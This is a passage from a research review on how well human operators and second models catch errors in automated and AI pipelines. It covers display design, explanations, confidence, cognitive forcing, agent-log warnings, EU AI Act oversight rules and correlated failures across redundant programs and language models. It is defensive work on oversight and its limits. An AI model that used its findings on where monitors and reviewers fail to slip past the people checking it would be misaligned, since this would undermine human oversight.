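The experts revised their own ratings for 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct AI scores. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. The experts had already rated the videos themselves, so keeping their rating was often the right response to a wrong AI score, not a failure to act on what they noticed. Only 17% of their revisions after planted errors moved towards the wrong score.

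The situation at the base is different because the recommendation is for an action the operator would not otherwise have taken. An operator who has doubts but presses "approve" has let the failure happen. The videos are therefore good evidence of whether experts recognise wrong outputs, but little evidence of whether they would stop a wrong action.

The researchers also planted the errors directly in the final scores. The AI system is a pipeline in which one agent watches the video and writes a report, and another scores factual accuracy from that report alone. If the first agent missed a false statement, the second would probably give a high score and justify it with reasons that fitted the report. The experts might find such an error harder to catch than a changed score. The researchers had removed planted errors that experts could not verify from the video, so the remaining ones were comparatively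 fair tests.

### A scientist working with AI agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) examines errors that arose during real work. One scientist directed a team of AI agents through three experiments at an X-ray facility at Brookhaven National Laboratory. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to specialist agents that operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and plotted the results. The researchers later used a language model to trace who had introduced each known error and who had caught it first, based on the full record of messages.

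| | Specialists' errors that the scientist caught first | Lead agent's errors that the scientist caught first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3 of 24 (12%) | 12 of 53 (23%) |
| Second experiment | 8 of 64 (12%) | 4 of 73 (5%) |
| Third experiment | 15 of 57 (26%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |

Each percentage is the scientist's share of the errors that somebody caught, not of all errors. If many errors went unnoticed, the scientist caught a smaller share of all errors than the table suggests. But a low percentage does not necessarily mean that the scientist was inattentive, because an agent may have caught some errors before the scientist had a chance to see them. With only one scientist, it is impossible to know whether the rise to 26% came from practice, the different aims of the third experiment or chance.

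The individual cases are more informative about upstream faults. In one, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent checked the setting and confirmed it was correct, but the scientist then noticed on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The specialist responsible for choosing measurements found that its program was not applying the setting, and corrected it.

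In this case, the scientist noticed from the plot that something was wrong, and an agent found and fixed the fault. The plot helped because it showed where the instrument had measured. A status line repeating the 0.01 mm setting would have matched the lead agent's mistaken report. In another case, the scientist noticed that measurements had drifted towards a different crystal structure from the one under study, which led the agents to find a bias in how they chose measurements. In both cases, the scientist had to know what the results should look like but didn't need to read the code.

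### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree about whether people can catch a machine's mistakes, but they tested different kinds of mistake.

| Setting | Where the error entered | Evidence people could check |
|---|---|---|
| Child-protection hotline | Upstream, by accident, in the models' inputs | The call and the county's records |
| Flight simulation | The aid's announcements and instructions | Accurate gauges |
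| Command simulation | The aid's information or recommendations | Data about the units and targets |
| Life-support simulation | The aid's diagnosis | Raw system data |
| Blood vessels | The final advice | The video |
| Teaching videos | The final scores, planted | The videos |
| X-ray experiments | Various stages, by accident | Plots, data, code and messages |

None of these studies planted a fault in an early component, ran the later components on the result, and measured how many people stopped the failure. Among the simulations, the life-support experiments came closest, since a wrong diagnosis could lead to a wrong repair. The hotline and the X-ray experiments had real upstream faults, but the researchers could not control when they occurred.

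Part of the disagreement also comes from the choice of measure, because people can follow wrong advice less often than right advice and still follow it more than half the time. Hotline workers investigated wrongly flagged cases less often than flagged cases in general, which looks encouraging, but they still investigated 57% of them. That is not far below the 65% of wrong instructions that students followed in the flight simulation, though the two figures are not equivalent, since some wrongly flagged families may have needed an investigation anyway.

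Access to independent information does not by itself explain the differences. The students in the flight simulation had perfectly accurate gauges and still followed wrong instructions. The hotline workers had usually learned about the case before they saw the score, and the teaching experts had rated the videos before they saw the AI's ratings, so both groups could compare the machine's output with a view they already held. The students, by contrast, got the aid's answer first and had to interrupt other work to look for evidence against it.

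Time probably contributed too. A worker on a half-hour call can look through a family's records, whereas the operator at the base has three minutes.

The evidence on expertise depends on the kind of expertise measured. Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear difference in how hotline workers compensated for wrong scores, whether they joined before or after the software arrived. Skill at the particular judgement seems more useful than length of service, as it was for the volunteers studying blood vessels. Even experienced people can lack the relevant knowledge. One of the teaching videos placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted this on their first viewing, although the AI flagged it.

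Several of these results may overstate how often operators would notice faults in a reliable pipeline, because errors were frequent in these studies. More than three-quarters of the hotline's scores were at least slightly wrong, the researchers altered 34 of the 120 scores for the teaching videos, and the X-ray team made 392 corrections in a little over 50 hours. People who often see a machine err have more reason to keep checking it than an operator who has approved a thousand correct recommendations in a row. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, encountering a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

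Errors are also harder to notice when the wrong output is plausible. Experts caught nearly twice as many four-point errors in the teaching scores as two-point errors. Upstream faults can be even harder to notice, because everything else on the operator's screen may be consistent with the first mistake. An operator at the base might catch a smaller share of these faults than the experts' 44%, unless the screen also showed the photograph.

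## Which displays and procedures help operators notice?

A good display helps operators catch more wrong outputs without making them reject more correct ones. Making operators more suspicious would also raise the false-alarm rate, as with the teaching experts. A display that showed the irrigation pipes to the operators at the military base could raise their catch rate without causing more false alarms.

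Few experiments report both rates. Many give only overall accuracy, or the distance between people's answers and the machine's advice.

### Showing more of the pipeline

Along with the recommendation, designers can show operators the source data, such as the photograph, so that operators can check the label directly. Designers can also show intermediate outputs, which help operators see where a mistake might have started, and the provenance of each item, including its age.

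*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports the best-known experiment in favour of showing operators more information. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. The simplest display showed only the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also added predicted outcomes and uncertainty. Each participant completed eight missions with each display, and the agent was wrong in three of the eight.

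Participants performed best with the fullest display, and their workload and response times did not increase. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this line of research, reports that they were also best at accepting the agent's correct recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. Stowers and colleagues ran a replication that separated uncertainty from predicted outcomes. Participants again performed best with the fullest display, but this time they took longer to respond.

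Showing operators a system's reasons helps them notice an upstream fault only if those reasons include the original evidence. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the agent made mistakes because its plan didn't account for information such as the commander's intent. Participants had that information, so seeing the agent's reasons could help them notice the omission. At the base, however, the planner's reason for firing would be "hostile launcher within range", which only repeats the wrong label.

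Helldin and colleagues (2014) studied a task closer to the base's problem, in which participants classified targets with the help of an automated classifier. According to the review, information about the sensors' accuracy and uncertainty helped participants classify more targets correctly, but it also slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

#### The age of information

Telling operators how old a piece of information is worked badly in one of the few experiments to test this remedy for outdated records. Wright, Chen and colleagues asked participants to guide a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. One version gave only the recommendation, and another added a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third gave the recommendation, the reason and the time since the agent had received the information,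 such as "1 hour".

In the first experiment, participants knew about conditions on the original route but not on the alternative. Giving the reason made them less complacent and improved their choice of route, but adding the time undid the improvement. The review suggests the time was hard to interpret. Participants who see that a fog report is an hour old can't tell whether the fog has cleared or thickened, so they have more to think about but no clear way to use the information. At the base, "position 4 minutes old" might be more useful if the display also said what the delay could mean, such as "the vehicle could now be 3 km away", though nobody seems to have tested that wording.

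In the second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, reasons seemed to harm people who had described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

The first experiment also shows why operators' trust is a poor measure of how well a display works. Participants reported more trust in the two versions they performed worse with.

Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five studies of agent transparency for Australia's defence science agency. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies further information made it worse. Bhaskara concluded that the findings did not settle how much or what type of information operators should receive.

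#### Labels over time and between models

A display can also make errors stand out by putting several outputs side by side. Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023), in *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, asked 20 employees of a technology company to find mistakes made by computer-vision models analysing video of a hospital construction site. Ten participants could search the images only with database queries. The other ten also had a timeline of how a model's label and score changed from frame to frame, and a chart that showed where two models disagreed, such as images in which one model had detected a worker and the other had not.

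The researchers sorted the mistakes into 11 kinds, such as those caused by motion blur. For the model that judged a worker's size in the picture, participants with the extra displays found an average of 20.3 images of each kind, compared with 6.4 for those without them. For the model that detected workers, the averages were 32.5 and 14.5. Participants with the displays also reported less mental effort.

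These participants knew that the models had made mistakes, and their only task was to find them, which is much easier than spotting a rare fault while approving decisions. The reported results also include no false-alarm rate. But a timeline seems well suited to faults like the one in Tempe, where the label alternated for seconds while the woman walked steadily across the road.

### When explanations do not help

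Showing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model that added up amounts for features such as floor area and bathrooms. Some could see these amounts, while others saw only the model's prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

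The test of error detection was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for the unusual combination, so its price was far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's workings stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

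The visible model had no offsetting benefit on ordinary apartments. People followed this simple model no more closely than the complex, hidden one, even though simply accepting the predictions would have made them more accurate. Participants without any model did worse on ordinary apartments but better on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Their third and fourth experiments support this. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned there was a model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. This time, people who saw the model's workings were no worse at correcting its mistakes than people who didn't. Making an estimate first may have forced them to look at the apartment, but this compares separate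 experiments that also differed in other ways.

In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's inflated prices than participants who didn't see the message. The disadvantage of the visible model essentially disappeared with the message but remained without it.

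The message is promising for upstream faults because it directs attention to the input and can be generated without knowing the right answer. But the researchers showed it only for apartments where the model was badly wrong. A real monitor would also flag unusual inputs that the pipeline had handled correctly, as the monitors for the runway detector did. People might then learn to ignore the message or start rejecting good outputs.

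#### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Professional knowledge did not solve the problem in a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients they also saw an AI model's prediction, and about half of the clinicians saw it alongside a heatmap that coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

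Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One model rated any patient aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia, and its heatmap highlighted features such as low bone density instead of the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
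|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' 73% accuracy without AI. The heatmap seemed to recover 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost with the biased model, but the result is compatible with anything from a benefit of about 7 points to a harm of about 3. The heatmap did not prevent most of the loss, even though clinicians had the X-ray in front of them.

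A clinician who sees colour over the bones has to work out that the model used the wrong part of the picture, and then decide how much to discount its answer. The heatmap does not show whether the patient has pneumonia. At the base, a heatmap over the irrigation pipes would be just as ambiguous, because an operator would expect a classifier to find the rockets there. An enlarged photograph without a heatmap might be more useful.

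The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with AI predictions, then with predictions and heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heatmaps, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they examined, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

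### Status or command

Designers also have to choose whether a display shows operators what is happening or what to do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the danger worse. The researchers divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. One group had no aid, another had a *status display* that showed the icing condition, and the third had a *command display* that showed how to respond.

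Status displays and command displays both helped pilots when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than pilots without one, and command displays did more harm. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended status displays unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. A pilot who is told only the condition still has to choose a response, and has a reason to compare the report with the aircraft's behavior.

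The experiment was small, and it does not show that a wrong status is harmless. An operator who believes the status "hostile launcher" will probably fire without a command. A status display is safer when it describes something the operator can check, such as "vehicle with long tubes, stopped in a field", but this leaves the operator more to work out in the three minutes available.

### Showing confidence

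McGuirl and Sarter (2006) returned to icing in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural-network-based aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its current assessment.

Pilots shown the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. Unlike an overall reliability of, say, 80%, a score that varies from case to case can show pilots which assessments to doubt, provided that it falls when the aid is wrong.

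With an upstream fault, the score may not fall. A component usually calculates its confidence on the assumption that its input is correct. In the worked example of transmission rates, the planner recommends the right action in 98% of cases after a correct situation assessment but in only 20% after a wrong one. Suppose the planner puts "98% confident" on the screen. If the classifier's score of 0.81 is the true probability that the label is correct, the figures for the whole pipeline are:

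probability that the assessment is right = 0.81 × 0.95 + 0.19 × 0.30 = 83%

probability that the action is right = 0.83 × 0.98 + 0.17 × 0.20 = 84%

The operator would see 98% when the evidence supports only 84%. The planner's figure is correct only as the probability that the action is right if the vehicle is a hostile launcher.

Carrying the classifier's uncertainty through to the screen would correct that figure, but it might not reveal the fault. A score of 0.81 can be right on average across all vehicles and still be wrong for every lorry carrying pipes, because the training data included almost no such lorries. The display would then falsely reassure operators each time one arrived.

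### Making people check

Operators can still ignore good evidence when they are busy or have grown used to correct recommendations. Three approaches try to change how they use that evidence.

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting people so that they think about advice instead of quickly accepting it. They asked 199 participants to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient in meals to make them healthier, using advice from a simulated AI. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. The researchers compared these designs with ordinary displays that gave the advice and an explanation immediately.

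Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice than the ordinary displays did, but they still sometimes followed it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a design that works well on average may do little for the operators who most need it.

The result fits the third apartment experiment and the findings on hotline workers and teaching experts, who had formed a view of the case before seeing the machine's output. But what people decide first probably matters a lot. If an operator's screen already shows a red marker and "threat high", making the firing decision before seeing the planner's recommendation doesn't help, because the wrong label has already affected that decision. To catch the classifier's mistake, the operator would have to identify the vehicle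 from the photograph before seeing the label.

#### Making a check cheaper

People may follow wrong advice because checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), with 731 participants in five studies. Participants solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI, and the researchers varied the maze's difficulty, the effort needed to check the AI's explanation and the reward for a right answer.

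In maze-solving tasks, explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when they made checking its answer much easier than solving the maze alone, as they did for hard mazes. They made little difference when the maze was easy to solve without them or when the explanation took a lot of work to follow. Higher rewards also made people more willing to check.

Heatmaps failed partly because they show what influenced the model without making its diagnosis easier to check. A path drawn through a maze makes the answer easy to check, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A photograph next to the words "rocket launcher" is more like the path, because an operator can compare the two, at least in daylight and at close range.

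*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft Research concept paper on tools for checking AI output, argues that the design should also depend on how often people have to check. A tool for checking every output has to be quick and show only the essentials, while one for occasional milestones can be much more thorough. An operator who gets a recommendation every minute could look at one photograph each time but not read a full log of the pipeline.

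#### Training with failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether training can keep people checking an automated aid's diagnoses. Twenty-four participants ran a simulated process-control system with a fault-diagnosis aid. During training, some experienced rare failures of the aid. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant data each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

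Participants who had experienced failures checked more of the data, but some complacency remained. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had tended to check less. The training therefore improved a habit that protects against wrong advice. With so few participants, the experiment provides weaker evidence of how many wrong actions the training would prevent.

Extra checking helps only if the data can reveal the fault. At the base, training should include wrong labels as well as planning mistakes, since operators who had seen only bad plans might learn to check only the plan. It should also include many correct recommendations, so that operators do not simply become more suspicious of everything.

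### Warnings about an agent's work

Similar problems arise when people supervise language-model agents, whose logs can be too long to read. *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested three interfaces for an agent that cleans data, builds prediction models and evaluates them. Fifteen people, five per interface, each completed two tasks, such as predicting which customers would cancel a subscription.

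One group saw the agent's raw log. A second saw layered summaries and warnings about suspicious steps, but had to find and fix the problems separately. The third used MUSE, which attached each warning to the relevant step, explained it on request and offered a choice of repairs. MUSE also let users select a result and ask for a check, such as a short program to recalculate an accuracy score.

| | Raw log | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
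|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Warnings raised | None | 39 | 36 |
| Average number of warnings each person fixed | – | 0.8 | 2.8 |

People using MUSE resolved about 14 of 36 warnings, while those whose warnings had no built-in repairs resolved about 4 of 39. The same software detected suspicious steps for both groups, so easier repair is a likely reason for the difference. Even with MUSE, most warnings remained unresolved.

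Users acted most consistently on warnings about how the agent had tested its prediction model, requesting revisions seven times in response. A typical warning concerned *single-split evaluation*, in which the agent tests the model on only one division of the data into training and test sets. The standard remedy is to repeat the test with other divisions, which a user can request without knowing much about the data.

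Warnings about what the data meant led to only two revisions and one question. Users most needed to understand these warnings, because unverified assumptions about the structure of the data were the most common mistake, at 56% of those the researchers categorised. If an agent assumes that a column records sales in dollars when it actually records units, the error carries into every later calculation that uses the column. A "revise" button makes the repair easier, but the user still has to know something about the business, or look it up, to decide whether the warning is right.

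Chen and colleagues do not report how many warnings were false, so some of the fixes may have been unnecessary. People using MUSE fixed more warnings and said they trusted the results more than people using the simpler warning display, but both groups completed nine of their ten tasks successfully. The extra trust is therefore not evidence that MUSE users caught more serious mistakes.

### A screen for the base

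One screen could combine several of these features. When the planner recommends firing, the screen first shows only the latest photograph, with an outline around the vehicle. The operator chooses what it is from a short list that includes "cannot tell". The screen then shows the classifier's label beside the operator's answer, followed by the radar track, the threat level and finally the recommended action.

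In the example of the farmer's lorry, an operator who has chosen "lorry with pipes" then sees the software's label, "rocket launcher, 0.81". The operator can see the contradiction without already suspecting the software. The approve button stays locked until the operator requests another picture or records a reason for accepting the label. Meanwhile, the shelter alarm sounds because the label might be right.

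| Feature of the screen | What experiments have tested | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph first, then the label | Deciding before seeing advice reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' meal task | That operators can identify vehicles well enough in a few seconds |
| Situation before recommended action | Wrong status displays did less harm than wrong commands in icing simulations | That the benefit remains when the same screen later shows a command |
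| Confidence for the label, updated with each picture | Updated confidence helped pilots in icing simulations | That the score falls for unfamiliar vehicles |
| Timeline of recent labels | Song and colleagues found that it helped people search for errors | That it helps people who are approving decisions |
| "Unusual load" notice | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a similar message helped when it was always right | That it still helps when some notices are false |
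| Line linking the threat level and the action to one photograph | None of these experiments tested this | That operators will stop counting them as separate evidence |
| Age of the picture, with how far the vehicle could have moved | Age alone undid the benefit of giving reasons in the RoboLeader experiment | That stating the consequence makes the age useful |
| Button to reject the label and rerun the later components | Chen and colleagues found that built-in repairs led to more fixes | That operators will use it correctly under time pressure |

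The photograph is the most important feature because it is the only one that gives the operator evidence independent of the classifier. The other features should stay small or open only on request, because extra numbers easily distracted people from the odd apartment. If testing shows that the timeline or the notice doesn't help operators, the base should remove it.

Operators would still miss some faults. A dark or blurred photograph might mislead the operator and the classifier in the same way. The screen would never appear if the classifier labelled a real launcher a farm lorry. The base could partly cover that case by sending operators the photograph of any vehicle that stops off the road within rocket range, whatever its label. This suggestion is also an inference, and following it would add to the operators' work.

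The screen could also cause new errors, because an operator who mistakes a launcher for a lorry in the photograph might override a correct label and leave the base exposed. The base would therefore need to run its operator test on both the old and new screens before switching.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

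- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

For most remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

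The Act does not require a particular display, and Article 14 sets no minimum rate for catching errors. A stop button and a warning about automation bias might look compliant, but they would do little about a wrong label if the operator could not see the evidence. The duties to let people detect anomalies and interpret outputs correctly are a stronger argument for showing source data and provenance. How much these duties require will depend on technical standards and on how regulators apply the law.

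These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. The loan pipeline would therefore come under Article 14 in December 2027. Article 14 would not cover the military base, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

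## Does a second reviewer or a second model help?

If one operator misses too many faults, the base could add a second operator, or a second model to check the first. The usual argument for doing so assumes that reviewers work independently. If three reviewers each miss 30% of faults, only 2.7% of faults (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three, so together they catch 97.3%.

This calculation holds only if every fault leaves a sign that a reviewer could notice. Suppose evidence against a wrong recommendation appears on the screen in only 40% of cases, and each reviewer notices it 70% of the time when it does. One reviewer then catches 0.40 × 0.70, or 28%, of all faults, and three catch 0.40 × 0.973, or about 39%. No number of reviewers can catch more than 40%, because in the other cases the evidence isn't on the screen.

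| Arrangement | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, evidence in 40% of cases | 28% |
| Three reviewers, same evidence | 39% |
| Unlimited reviewers, same evidence | 40% |
| Two reviewers with separate, independent evidence, each available in 40% of cases | 48% |
| One reviewer, evidence in 80% of cases | 56% |
| Three reviewers, evidence in 80% of cases | 78% |

Doubling the evidence available to one reviewer helps more than adding any number of reviewers. This limit on what extra reviewers contribute is easy to overlook in test results. For example, a base that measured a 28% catch rate for one operator would expect three operators to catch 63% of faults if it assumed they were independent.

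Juries face the same limit. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough jury is almost certain to reach the right verdict. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004), the jurors' votes depend on a shared body of evidence instead of directly on the truth. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. A hundred reviewers who saw only "hostile launcher, threat high" would probably all approve the shot at the farmer.

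More reviewers therefore help when people overlook evidence in front of them, but if the evidence is missing, the remedy is more information. The base could find out which problem it has by showing several operators the same test faults. If different operators miss different faults, a second operator should help. If they all miss the classifier's faults, they probably lack the evidence or the knowledge to interpret it.

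### Programs that failed together

Engineers tested the independence assumption on software first. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them side by side and uses the majority output. This method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

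Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The researchers suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

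The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it so strongly that the researchers published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But the researchers had originally rejected the assumption that versions fail independently only for this problem, and had said that several versions might still be useful if engineers allowed for shared failures when estimating reliability.

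Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the test with AI agents as the programmers, using the same specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the programs passed the entry test. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

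Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. But if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' agents and in all three programming languages.

### Models that share mistakes

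Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results from 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been choosing among the wrong answers at random. In another set, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

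A second model can miss many more errors if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a pipeline flags a case whenever the two models give different answers. If the second model is wrong in half of the cases where the first is wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, 30% of the first model's errors pass without a flag. If the second model had an independent error rate of 10%, and the two matched only by chance when both were wrong, about 3% would pass.

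Asking the second model to grade the first one's answer does not avoid the problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to judge other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Some of the measured agreement between models may come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models apparently got wrong, and found that the models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, and one tempting option can attract many models.

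A majority vote can add little when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote did not always select it. Giving weaker models an equal vote probably also lowered the vote's accuracy.

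Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the ceiling on accuracy for any system that picks one of its models' answers, by voting or otherwise. Such a system cannot be right on a question that every model gets wrong. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models, from 21 providers, got the same 5.2% wrong, so the ceiling was 94.8%. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all would fail on only about 2%. Checking models two at a time can therefore underestimate how often they all fail together. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

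Using different models helps more than asking one model in different ways. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and simulated majority votes among the rest. A vote among five programs raised the average share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the instructions made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem permits.

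Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, whereas Kim and colleagues found more agreement among accurate models. One study counted identical wrong answers on multiple-choice questions, and the other counted programs that failed the same tests. A team that wants a second model should therefore measure shared errors on its own task. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends repeating the measurement whenever a model changes, because companies train on overlapping public data, which makes a different brand weak evidence of independence.

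### Knowing that somebody else is checking

People may also try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In two experiments reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) asked people to monitor and cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks. Some worked alone and others with a partner. Some of those with partners expected only the team's performance to count, while others expected individual feedback.

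People with partners who expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. Two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. A drop of that size can cancel the benefit of a partner when people are good at the task. If one person alone would catch 90% of failures, two partners who each caught 67.5% would together catch about 89%, assuming independence. When people expected individual feedback, those with partners worked about as hard as those alone, and the pairs found more failures than people working alone.

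People may also check less carefully when a machine has checked first. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each person looked and for how long. Half of the students worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects.

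Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while students working alone found 4.2, although both groups searched about the same area for about the same time. The researchers suggest that the students with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw. Similarly, some people in the life-support experiments opened the right data and still missed the contradiction.

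The result is fairly fragile. It is based on five defects per person, and the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test. The researchers had also scripted the robot's marks, so it did not inspect anything itself.

### Where a second check adds catches

The same experiment also gives a reason to keep the robot. It marked 91 of the 96 defects and students added 3.3, so together they would have found about 98%, provided the students left the correct marks in place. Students alone found 80%. The team would have done much better even though reduced attention made students miss about twice as many of the defects the robot had missed (1.7 instead of 0.8).

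Two people can do better than the independence calculation predicts. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants searched noisy pictures, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E among similar-looking Fs. In the first experiment, some of the 60 participants worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Neither partner saw the other's marks.

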